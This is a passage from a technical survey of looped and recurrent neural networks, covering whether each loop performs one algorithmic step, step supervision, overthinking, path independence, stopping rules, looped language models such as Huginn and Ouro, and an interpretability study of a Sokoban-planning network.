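| 2 layers | 16 | about one edge per loop in two of three runs, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 layers | 8 | about one edge per loop on average, with a slow start and later two edges in one loop |
| 8 layers | 4 | several edges per loop, finished in the last loop |

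The same network also had to answer questions about 15 edges in 16 loops, which requires about one edge per loop. Its use of 16 loops for eight edges, or half an edge per loop, therefore need not contradict the rule of Zhang and colleagues. The network did take the longer route on a 12-edge walk, where the probes found all 12 vertices of the forward route, although going backwards around the cycle would have taken only four edges. The comparison is less clear for the network with eight loops, since 15 edges would require almost two per loop unless it used the shorter route.

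In the third run with 16 loops, the network was 99% accurate even though six of the seven intermediate vertices never became readable. The same architecture and training procedure can therefore produce networks that solve the task with or without a readable sequence of steps.

Interchange interventions give mixed support for a step-by-step mapping. Sesodia and colleagues copied the state around the answer position from an input with the same cycle but a different starting vertex. In two of the three main runs of the eight-loop network, copying it after loop 2 or any later loop always produced the other input's answer. That would also happen if the copied state held only the other starting vertex, since both inputs have the same edges. In a stricter test, the state came from an input with a different cycle. If each loop extends the walk by building on the last, the network should have continued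 from the copied vertex along the edges of its own input. Only one of five runs did this more often than chance, and in at most 19% of cases. The probe evidence for an orderly sequence of vertices is therefore stronger than the intervention evidence that each loop extends the walk from the vertex just reached.

### Changing the number of loops after learning

If the number of training loops sets the speed, further training with a different number should change it. Zhang and colleagues took networks that had learned with one schedule and continued training them with another:

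| Task | Original loops | New loops | Successful runs | Speed before | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | n | log₂ n + 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| S₄ | n | log₂ n + 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| S₄ | log₂ n + 3 | n | 4 of 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

For comparison, only 8 of 22 networks learned A₅ from scratch with n loops, and most of the others never got past the second position. The serial algorithm is evidently hard to find, but a network that has it can easily learn to run it at another speed.

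Further training can therefore make a mapping outdated even if the network still works serially. In the A₅ networks, p₁₀ settled at about loop 10 before the change and at about loop 5 afterwards.

### Supervising every step

Designers who want one step per loop can also train for it directly. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides data for this with 30 textbook algorithms, including breadth-first and depth-first search. Each example includes an input, an output and hints, which record the algorithm's state after every step. A network applies the same block repeatedly, and training compares its prediction after each loop with the corresponding hint. The number of hints also sets the number of loops, even during testing.

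In the benchmark's version of insertion sort, the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 becomes 2, 5, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and finally 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A textbook program moves each number backwards one place at a time. The benchmark skips these smaller moves because a network can compare a number with all the others at once. Its designers tried to make every hint predictable from the previous one with a single exchange of information between vertices, so they had already adjusted each step to fit one loop.

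Hints make networks follow the algorithm more closely but help less with final answers, according to Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs that differed from the training data.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, compared networks trained with and without hints on insertion sort. After every loop they counted how many outputs had reached their final value, which is close to measuring convergence time at a single input length. The predicted list changed step by step with hints, whereas almost all the outputs settled in the first few loops without them.

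The form of the output helps explain this. Each number has to point to its predecessor in sorted order, the largest of the numbers smaller than it, and the network can find all the predecessors at the same time, without waiting for a partly sorted list. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also found that the number of loops hardly mattered. Accuracy was 90.7% when the number of loops grew in proportion to the length of the list and 91.0% when it grew with the square of the length. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make a network work serially if the task has an easy parallel solution.

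Training with hints can also fail to connect the steps a network predicts with its answer. The hint-trained networks had one output for the current hint and another for the final result. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova read the result output during the run, it did not follow the progress of the hint output. They suggest that the network may treat predicting hints as a separate task.

Their improved network without hints beat the standard network trained with hints on 14 of 18 tasks. It also fed additional intermediate values back into itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing hints. Depth-first search was one of the four exceptions, scoring 34.5% without hints and 39.7% with them. It would make sense for hints to help there, because the order of visits is hard to compute in parallel, but neither network did the task well.

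Training with hints works better when the network also learns to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the algorithm's next step. For example, bubble sort starts by comparing 2 and 1 in both 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3. Bevilacqua and colleagues trained networks to represent inputs in the same way when the algorithm's next step is identical. For insertion sort on lists of 64 numbers, this raised accuracy from 75.3% with ordinary hint training to 92.7%.

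Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, applied step supervision to looped transformers. They divide a written solution into rounds and train loop t to predict the text of round t. Given 3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3, the first loop should produce 6 + 6 ÷ 3, the second 6 + 2 and the third 8. The training loss is

L = L_answer + λ L_steps

where L_steps averages the prediction errors over the loops and λ sets their weight. The number of loops equals the number of rounds, so harder problems get more of them.

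On arithmetic and two other tasks, these networks beat ordinary looped transformers on problems longer than those in training, and both kinds of looped network beat transformers that wrote out their steps as text. In the task where Yu and colleagues checked the intermediate text position by position, it was almost entirely correct. This shows that the output layer can decode round t after loop t, but not that loop t + 1 uses the decoded information.

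Training can supervise individual steps without assigning them to particular loops. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives each step its own block of positions in the sequence and supervises all the blocks together after the final loop. The positions show the order of the steps, and the loops can work on all the steps at once.

### Why streamed inputs failed on the group tasks

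Zhang and colleagues tried to force the network to work serially by revealing one new input element per loop, so that it could not compute pᵢ before element i arrived. Networks trained on parity learned the task well and handled sequences four times as long as those in training. The method failed on A₅ and S₅, and adding a training target after every loop for the elements revealed so far did not help.

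The lack of step-by-step targets therefore cannot explain the failure. The difficulty of a single step may explain more of it. A parity step has four possible cases and an A₅ step has 3,600, while steps in the CLRS benchmark are simple by design. A schedule controls when the network can perform an operation but does not teach the network how to perform it. On S₅, networks that received the whole input also failed until they were trained on pairs. Zhang and colleagues report no test that combines this training with streaming.

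For A₅ there must be a further reason, because some networks did learn it when they received the whole sequence at the start. One possible reason is that streaming leaves too little time to prepare the last element, which arrives only a few loops before the end. A network given the whole sequence can prepare that element during all the earlier loops.

A network may also fail to learn one step per loop even when its architecture can perform it. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (Roy and Karmakar, 2026) presents a hand-built block that performs exactly one update of an algorithm for inferring causal graphs, but the ordinary attention models trained in the paper did not reliably learn the same update. The algorithm also illustrates why supervision has to cover the complete state. Besides the current graph, it keeps a number called the multiplier. Two runs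 with the same graph but different multipliers can have different next steps, so targets that showed only the graph would leave out information the next loop needs.

### One block, different steps

Wu and colleagues trained networks to walk eight edges along directed cycles and graded only the final answer. One network's pace differed from walk to walk, and the pace could also change within a walk. A network with six loops advanced at irregular speeds to fit the eight edges into those loops, then stayed at the answer if it ran for more.

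To test whether the state entering the block controls what the block does, they took such a network after its sixth loop and inserted a small trained linear map before one more loop, keeping the block's weights frozen. The map adjusted each token separately, so it could not gather information about the graph, and the block still had to find the next vertex. With one map, the network advanced one edge in 99.6% of cases, up from 48.2% without a map. With another, it advanced two edges in 98.2% of cases. The same weights can therefore carry out different steps depending on the state they receive.

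Part of the difference between one-edge and two-edge runs comes from which tokens the network attends to. In three networks, Wu and colleagues took the second layer's attention weights from a two-edge run and used them in a one-edge run on the same input, leaving the information at each token unchanged. This raised the share of two-edge answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The opposite swap raised the share of one-edge answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. The result may not hold for every looped network, because Wu and colleagues chose these three for showing both speeds in normal operation.

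Wu and colleagues also trained five pairs of networks with eight loops that differed only in supervision. One network in each pair received a target after every loop, each one edge further than the last, while the other received only the final answer. In a ninth loop without a map, the step-supervised networks advanced one edge, while the others stayed where they were. With suitable maps, the step-supervised networks could advance one edge in 100% of cases and two edges in 13.2%, compared with 66.5% and 50.5% for the networks trained only on final answers. Step supervision made the mapping more regular but limited what the block could do in one loop.

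This limit could matter for large looped language models, which have few loops. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists four loops for Ouro and 32 for Huginn, and uses two in its own model. At one step per loop, Ouro could perform only four steps before producing a token.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro on a task in which each step deletes the leftmost pair of neighbouring antonyms from a list of words. When supervised on each step, the model made one deletion per loop. When trained only on final answers, it correctly answered 255 of 256 questions about one to four deletions by the third loop. They then trained linear maps on up to eight deletions so that the same four loops could handle more of them. On questions about five to eight deletions, the version trained on final answers reached 98.0% accuracy and the step-supervised version reached 7.8%.

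## Running a recurrent network longer than it was trained to run

A looped network can run for more loops than it used in training. If each loop performs one step of a search, the extra loops should let the network solve problems larger than any in its training data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this idea with their looped convolutional networks. One task was prefix sums, which means computing the parity of the bits up to each position in a string. They trained the networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on longer ones. With ten loops, as in training, the looped networks solved 31% of 40-bit strings, not much better than the 25% for equally deep networks with separate layers. With extra loops, they solved more than 90%. The networks with separate layers solved at most 53%, even with hundreds of layers.

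The second task was to mark the shortest path through a maze. Networks trained with 20 loops on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes with 20 loops and over 70% with 25. (These sizes count walls as well as corridors.) But extra loops could also introduce errors. In one example, a network had the correct path after loops 7 and 8, then got a few squares wrong in loop 9. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the answer from the loop where the network's confidence was highest.

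### Supplying the problem again in every loop

Researchers call it overthinking when extra loops spoil a correct answer. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam et al., 2022) proposed two remedies. Earlier networks received the maze only once, before the first loop, so their internal state had to carry a copy of the maze along with the partial solution. Small errors in that copy could build up over many loops. The first remedy, recall, supplies the original problem x again in every loop. This changes the network's update from sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ) to sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, x), which has the same form as a search step.

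The second remedy changes the training. The procedure runs the network for a random number of loops, treats the result as a new starting state, runs it for another random number of loops and scores the answer. The total is at most 30 loops, and only the second set contributes to the weight updates. Because training can start from the state after any loop, a behaviour that works only in, say, loop five does little to reduce the loss. Bansal and colleagues call this term of the training objective the progressive loss.

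| Task | Training size | Test size | Without either remedy | Recall only | Recall and progressive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 0% | about 97%, but in twice as many loops | 97%, in about 200 loops |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 59 × 59 | failed | 83% | 97% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 201 × 201 | – | – | 74% |

Most of the failures on the largest mazes were small. Of the 100 test mazes, 20 had exactly one wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. The random starting point improved accuracy, which fell from 97% to 90% on 512-bit strings when the second set of loops always began from the initial state.

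The convolutional design probably helped. As in value iteration networks, information moves at most one position per layer, so at most five per loop of four or five layers. The network has to work its way along the string, and 512 bits in about 200 loops comes to roughly 2.5 positions per loop. Transformers don't have this restriction. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on the same 32-bit strings with one loop per bit. Two failed at 64 bits. The other two solved at least 96% of 128-bit strings, but none of the four solved any 256-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues think restricting the network to nearby positions protects it from interference by distant ones.

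### Which algorithm did the maze networks learn?

Success on larger mazes is only partial evidence that the network has learned a general method, because mazes can differ in more than size. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the maze network of Bansal and colleagues on both size and other features. With 3,000 loops, the network solved every test maze up to 99 × 99. But all the training mazes started at a dead end, and when Knutson and colleagues allowed starting squares with several open neighbours, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also dropped sharply on mazes with circular routes, and running the network for more than 30 loops did not help.

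The network's failures on circular routes suggested that it was using dead-end filling, because its answer included the whole circle. Dead-end filling repeatedly closes off every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In a maze without circular routes, this leaves only the path from start to goal. A circle has no dead ends, so the algorithm never removes it. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without circular routes, and the network's output matched the algorithm's in 98.8% of cases, including many where both were wrong.

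Dead-end filling proceeds in a different order from breadth-first search and usually takes a different number of steps. Suppose the start is vertex 1 of the ten-vertex chain and the goal is vertex 4. Breadth-first search reaches the goal in three steps, while dead-end filling takes six to close vertices 10 down to 5. If the goal is vertex 10, breadth-first search needs nine steps and dead-end filling needs none, because there is nothing to close. Researchers who looked for a frontier spreading from the start would be testing for the wrong algorithm, even though the network solves almost every maze of the kind it was trained on.

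The match with dead-end filling is not exact either. The algorithm works when the start has several neighbours, but the network often fails in that case. The 98.8% figure also compares only final outputs, so it does not show whether the network closes the same squares in the same order.

Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on mazes with circular routes. Opening 1% of the walls in the training mazes greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at solving larger mazes. They behaved less like an algorithm that runs for as long as it needs to, and their mistakes no longer resembled those of any algorithm that the researchers could identify.

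### Path independence

A network that runs for thousands of loops should be able to recover from an error in its state. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) studied a strong form of this property, called path independence, in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. A network is path independent on an input if it ends up behaving the same way whatever state it starts from. In their example, the rule xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting value. The rule xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 1 is not, because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

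To measure path independence, researchers run a network on one input until it settles, then run it again on the same input, starting from the state in which it settled on a different input. The score is the cosine similarity between the two final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. One maze network with a score of 0.32 solved 87% of 13 × 13 mazes from its usual starting state, but none from starting states chosen to mislead it. A network with a score of 1.00 solved all of them from both kinds of starting state.

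Networks with higher scores generally did better on harder problems when given more loops. To test whether path independence was the cause, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in several ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of loops, raised both the score and the accuracy, while penalizing path independence lowered both. These results are better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation is, although varying the number of loops might also help for other reasons.

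The path independence score predicts accuracy on longer sequences less well among networks trained with the same recipe. Zhang and colleagues compared three groups of 16 looped transformers that differed within each group only in their random seeds. The correlation between path independence and accuracy on longer sequences was 0.31 for S₄ (rearrangements of four objects), −0.66 for A₅ and 0.21 for parity. A simpler and much better predictor was how much of a sequence of the longest training length the network had solved by the end of its usual number of loops, with correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58.

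Path independence also restricts which algorithm a network can be running. Breadth-first search is not path independent, because its update adds vertices but never removes any. On the chain cut between vertices 5 and 6, vertices 6 to 10 stay marked as reached if they start out marked. Dead-end filling is not path independent either, because it never reopens a filled square. Value iteration does recover from a wrong starting state. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step shrinks the largest error in the values to at most 90% of its size, so 22 steps remove over nine tenths of any initial error.

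Bansal and colleagues let a maze network solve one maze for 50 loops, then kept its internal state but supplied a different maze. Networks with recall solved the new maze. They also recovered when the researchers set their whole state to zero. The learned update must therefore be able to discard old results, which neither plain breadth-first search nor plain dead-end filling can do.

### Fixed points and what they hide

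Once a search has finished, another step should change nothing. After nine steps on the chain, breadth-first search has reached all ten vertices, and F(s₉, x) = s₉. A state that the update leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. A network that implements the search should therefore stay at the correct answer if it keeps running. When a network overthinks, either the correct state was not a fixed point or small errors pushed the network away from it.

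A recurrent network's answer stays the same once the part of its internal state that determines the answer stops changing, even if the rest keeps changing. Knutson and colleagues found that the state of Bansal and colleagues' maze network usually ended up alternating between two points. This happened on 79 of 100 mazes at 9 × 9 and on at least 95 of 100 at sizes from 29 × 29 to 59 × 59. On some other mazes, the state alternated between two closed curves. These patterns had no relation to accuracy, and the network solved the mazes perfectly. The maze network of Anil and colleagues always settled at a single point but made more mistakes on large mazes.

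A fixed point, like the equilibrium model of bubble sort, contains little information about how the network got there. After twenty loops on the chain, a network that extends the reached set by one edge per loop could be in the same state as one that doubles the distance each loop. After that, skipping a loop or comparing it with the next one reveals nothing about the earlier steps.

Changing the input of a network that has settled on an answer can restart some of its computation. Bansal and colleagues let their prefix-sum networks solve a 48-bit string, then flipped one input bit and counted the loops until the answer was correct again. The closer the flipped bit is to the start of the string, the more of the answer changes. Recovery time fell linearly as the position of the flipped bit moved towards the end, as we would expect if the correction travels along the string at a constant speed.

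### When to stop

Zhang and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of loops at test time. The table shows the average proportion of correct positions. In training, the S₄ networks had about eight loops for 32 elements, and the S₅ networks had one per element. The A₅ networks first learned the task with one loop per element and then trained further on the shorter schedule.

| Task | Length | 4 loops | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
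|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₄ | 32 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| S₄ | 64 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| S₅ | 32 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.99 | – |
| S₅ | 64 | – | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| A₅ | 32 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The S₅ networks advance one position per loop, and their accuracy at length 32 is almost exactly the number of loops divided by the length. They solve half of the sequence in 16 loops and all of it in 32. The S₄ networks advance about two positions per loop. Their accuracy improves up to 16 loops, twice as many as in training, and then falls. The A₅ networks lose nearly all their accuracy by loop 48.

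These results suggest a stopping rule. A network that completes v positions per loop needs about n/v loops, rounded up, for a sequence of length n. Researchers can measure v on sequences of the training lengths. Its value there depends on how many loops the network had in training. For an S₄ network with v = 2, the rule gives 16 loops at length 32, the number at which accuracy peaks. At length 48 it gives 24 loops, whereas the training schedule would allow only nine. Zhang and colleagues report that on one such network the rule came close to the best accuracy achievable with any number of loops.

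The rule determines when to stop, but it can't fix a network that breaks down before that point. At length 64, the rule sets 32 loops for the S₄ networks, and they get 60% of positions right. Their best result at any tested number of loops is 66%.

The rule is harder to apply to a graph search, because the number of steps depends on the distance to the goal, which the search itself has to find. The number of vertices gives an upper limit, but on most graphs this is far more loops than the search needs, and running them all is safe only if the extra loops don't make the network's answer worse.

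Stopping when the internal state no longer changes is a common alternative. As Knutson and colleagues point out, the network never stops under this rule if its state keeps alternating between two points. Stopping when the answer repeats can end the search too early. A breadth-first search from vertex 1 of the chain gives the same answer, that vertex 10 has not been reached, after each of the first eight steps, so this rule would stop it after the second.

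A network can also learn when to stop. Bansal and colleagues describe adaptive computation time, a 2016 method in which an extra unit estimates whether the computation should continue, and training penalizes long runs. A later version, PonderNet, makes stopping probabilistic and encourages varied numbers of loops. According to Anil and colleagues, PonderNet could solve parity problems harder than those in training. Learned stopping needs no formula for the number of steps, but the stopping unit has to work on problems larger than those it was trained on.

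Training a network to finish quickly may make this harder. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalized errors more heavily in later loops. The resulting networks solved 94% of 33 × 33 mazes but no 59 × 59 mazes. Bansal and colleagues prefer networks that stay at the correct answer because they need no stopping rule. Gao and colleagues list several newer methods for looped language models. Some stabilize the update, and others stop at random points during training.

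### Looped language models

Huginn and Ouro apply the same idea to language. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, passes text through two ordinary layers, then repeatedly through a block of four layers, and finally through two more ordinary layers. The block receives the output of the first two layers again in every loop. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers (48 in the version with 2.6 billion parameters) and does not receive its input again. It is trained to make a prediction after each of its four loops.

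Running these models for longer has brought limited gains. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that Huginn correctly answered 26.7% of 1,319 school mathematics problems with 8 loops, 38.2% with 16, 39.1% with 32 and 39.7% with 64. Going from 32 to 64 loops added about eight correct answers and roughly halved the speed. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports that a looped version of Nanochat, a small chat model, did not improve on such problems beyond four loops, the average number in training. Ouro gets worse when it runs for more than its usual four loops.

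In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) connect these differences to stability. They ran four models for 128 loops and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. The outputs settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops, but never in Ouro. In the three that settled, each layer in the block reached its own fixed point, so the state went through the same cycle in every loop. This differs from the alternation in the maze network, where successive loops ended in different states.

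To test whether stability matters, Blayney and colleagues built small versions of Parcae with the update

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + (terms that depend on the input and on the layers)

Here ρ is a fixed number that determines how much of the old state carries over directly in each loop. With ρ = 0.25, only 1/256 of the state remains after four loops, apart from what the other terms preserve. With ρ = 1, all of it remains and additions accumulate. The models were trained with at most 16 loops. When run for more loops, the model with ρ = 1 got worse at predicting text and its internal state kept growing, while the model with ρ = 0.25 remained stable. Supplying the input again also made most of the tested architectures more stable, consistent with the maze results.

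Blayney and colleagues also examined what the layers do within each loop. In ordinary language models, some layers mainly exchange information between tokens, later ones build representations useful for answering questions, and the last ones refine the prediction of the next token. Each loop of Ouro goes through roughly this whole sequence. In later loops, its first layers turn the refined prediction back into a more general representation. The converted Llama model repeats the middle part of the sequence. Huginn's loops also resemble each other, but its pattern of information exchange doesn't match that of any ordinary model in the comparison.

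Repeating a block adds less capacity than adding new layers. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, always with 20 layers' worth of computation. They then fitted a formula in which a looped model predicts text as well as an ordinary model with

N_once + r^φ × N_repeated

parameters, where r is the number of loops, N_repeated counts the parameters in the block and N_once counts the rest. If φ were 1, each loop would be worth a separate block, and if it were 0, extra loops would add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, so four loops through a block are worth about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but cost as much to train as one with a billion.

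The exponent depends on the model's design and training. It fell to 0.38 when training computed gradients only for the last few loops, a common way to save memory, and rose to 0.65 when several parallel streams carried information between loops. The exponent also measures average success at predicting text, which may understate the value of loops for reasoning. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning when both used the same amount of computation at test time, though the ordinary model remained stronger on factual knowledge.

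### Is each loop a step of reasoning?

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for evidence that Huginn, a looped language model, works through a problem internally, one step per loop, instead of writing the steps out. They tracked when intermediate and final results became readable in its internal states and found little evidence of an orderly sequence. What they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, so steps might exist in a form these methods miss.

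In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a different method, which estimates how changing an internal state would affect later states and the model's output words. One prompt was about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt does not name Italy, but the concept is present in Ouro's second loop and again in its third. The method cannot trace it from one loop to the other. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its content into a prediction of the next word and that the following loop rebuilds the content from that prediction. To change a concept in Ouro, they had to intervene in all the remaining loops, because each one tended to restore the original.

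Huginn keeps such content through all 16 loops studied, but only by continually recomputing it from the input. Interventions affected only about the next two loops. This is a problem for a step-by-step mapping, which requires that overwriting the state after step 5 changes every later step that depends on it. However, the interventions concerned concepts such as Italy, and a search state might behave differently.

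The evidence for orderly steps comes from small models trained on a single task. Kaissis and colleagues trained a looped transformer to compute parity on strings of up to 21 bits, and it was fully accurate on 40-bit strings. On the alternating input 0, 1, 0, 1, its internal state cycled through four states. A bit-by-bit computation would produce such a cycle, because the running parity of this string repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0. This cycle is the computation, unlike the cycles of a model that has already settled. A table that assigned a parity to each of the four states predicted the right answer for about 93% of ordinary 40-bit strings.

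*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) trains four-layer transformers to read a list of directed edges and decide which of two vertices can be reached from a starting vertex. Before answering, some of the models feed their last output vector back in as the next input, six times in all. The training problems needed paths of 3 to 6 edges, and the test problems needed 7 to 12. The models that reused their own vectors did best on the longer paths. Models that had learned to write out the path did worst, partly because they chose the first vertex by how many edges it had.

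Cheng and Zhang then made pairs of graphs that differed in two edges at a chosen distance from the start, so that the correct answers were opposite. They copied the vector from one of the six steps in one run into the other run, whose list of edges they left unchanged. In the model that had to answer from the six vectors alone, copying an early vector could change the answer when the graphs differed near the start, but only later vectors had this effect when the difference was further away. When the graphs differed at the fourth edge, copying a vector could raise the share of answers that followed the other graph by 70 percentage points. In the similar test by Sesodia and colleagues on looped networks, copying the state rarely changed the answer in this way.

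Even in this model, a pass does not correspond to exactly one edge. Accuracy hardly changed when the model ran for five or seven passes instead of six, and to follow a path of 12 edges in six passes, it would have to cover an average of two edges per pass. Cheng and Zhang call this a soft loop, in which later parts of the search occur in later passes but the number of edges per pass is not fixed.

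For large looped models, the loop count is therefore a poor guide to the number of search steps. If a model's state is the same after loops 20 and 21, those loops cannot hold different stages of an unfinished search. Only loops before the state settles can hold different stages, and in Huginn the representations that help it answer questions stop improving after about ten loops. Ouro has four loops, each containing a full sequence of layers. A longer search in either model would have to take several steps within a loop or continue over several generated tokens.

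## Layers, ticks and moves in a network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks into boxes to push them onto targets, but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes, four targets and an area of 8 × 8 squares inside the outer walls.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The networks received rewards for boxes on targets and for finished levels, but no model of the rules and no built-in search procedure. The best one solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Trained networks solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when forced to stand still for up to ten moves at the start of a level.

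### Nine updates per move

The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, and its internal state has the same layout as the board. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all squares, in effect a map of the board. A layer updates each square's numbers using the 3 × 3 patch around that square in the layer's own earlier state, in the output of the layer below and in an encoded picture of the board.

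The most studied version, DRC(3,3), is the one with three layers and three ticks per move. Each layer has its own weights, which stay the same from tick to tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. Because the state carries over between moves, the updates form one continuous series. Counting moves t, ticks n and layers d from zero, the running number of an update is

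u = 9t + 3n + d

One search step could correspond to one layer update, one tick or one move. The network updates three layers per tick and runs three ticks per move, so it would take nine, three or one search steps per move, respectively. A 3 × 3 patch reaches only adjacent squares, so each layer update can extend a planned route by at most one square, or nine squares per move. However, a route can start out several squares long because the encoder covers a wider area of the board. The network also has a pooling connection that gives each layer a summary of the whole board at every tick.

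The division into ticks is not essential. Guez and colleagues also trained a network with nine different layers and one tick per move. It learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) but ended up about as good. When they trained both on medium-difficulty levels, it solved 94% and DRC(3,3) solved 91.5%. A single layer with nine ticks did worse. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in both variants too.

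### Routes stored as directions

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of a trained DRC(3,3) and worked out how it builds a plan. They call 59 of the channels path channels. In a box-right channel, for example, a square is active if the network plans to push a box to the right from that square. Other path channels do the same for the other directions and for the player's movements. A planned route is a sequence of active squares, each giving the direction to the next.

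Short-term path channels hold pushes up to about ten moves ahead, and long-term path channels hold pushes roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions at different times, the later push stays in a long-term channel until the player has made the earlier one, and then moves to a short-term channel.

The encoder starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets. Small sets of weights called extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. If the network plans to push a box right from one square, a forward kernel activates "right" on the next square, and a backward kernel activates it on the square before. Other kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. Walls, boxes and targets send negative signals that end the extension.

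The ten-vertex chain can serve as a corridor, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 10. The finished plan is to push right from squares 1 to 9. If the plan starts with one active square at each end and every update extends both pieces by one square, it grows like this:

| Updates | Active squares, growing from the box | Active squares, growing from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 |
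| 1 | 1 to 2 | 8 to 9 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 6 to 9 |
| 4 | 1 to 5 | 5 to 9 |

The pieces meet after four updates, whereas breadth-first search from one end takes nine steps.

The same kernels also remove routes that fail. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It ran into a wall, where the activation became strongly negative. The kernels passed this negative value back square by square, weakening the route as far as the fork. The other branch then became active and connected to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the pruning stopped and the network planned a route straight through the wall.

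They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which a square's activation had dropped by more than half next to a square with negative activation. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the drop in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term channels. Short-term channels for different directions also suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest direction wins. Negative values play a part in this too, which may explain the lower figure.

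This competition does not always select the shortest route. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its last stretch was straight and arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every move, but the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually finds short routes only because they connect sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider this mismatch with the reward benign, but they regard the network as a real example of the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues described.

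### Do the path channels control the agent?

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested which channels carry the plan from move to move by erasing what a group of channels had accumulated. They replaced the group's stored values with those the network computes from the previous board alone, starting from an empty state. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6% when they erased the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

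These percentages are relative to the intact network's solve rate, not percentage points. The paper also reports a 100% drop when damage left no level solved, although the intact network solves only 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. From that 76.6%, erasing the path channels would leave a solve rate of about 32%, and erasing the others would leave about 69%.

In another test, the researchers edited channels in 10,000 game situations and counted a success when they could make the agent take at least one alternative action. Editing the box and agent channels together succeeded in 88.1% of cases, the box channels alone in 86.3% and the agent channels alone in 53.2%. The test included situations where the player was pushing a box, in which the agent channels don't matter. The success criterion is generous because a single alternative action is enough. In an earlier study of the same network,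 *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made edits with a probe for box directions. They succeeded in 82.5% of cases when any alternative direction counted, but in only 49.3% on average.

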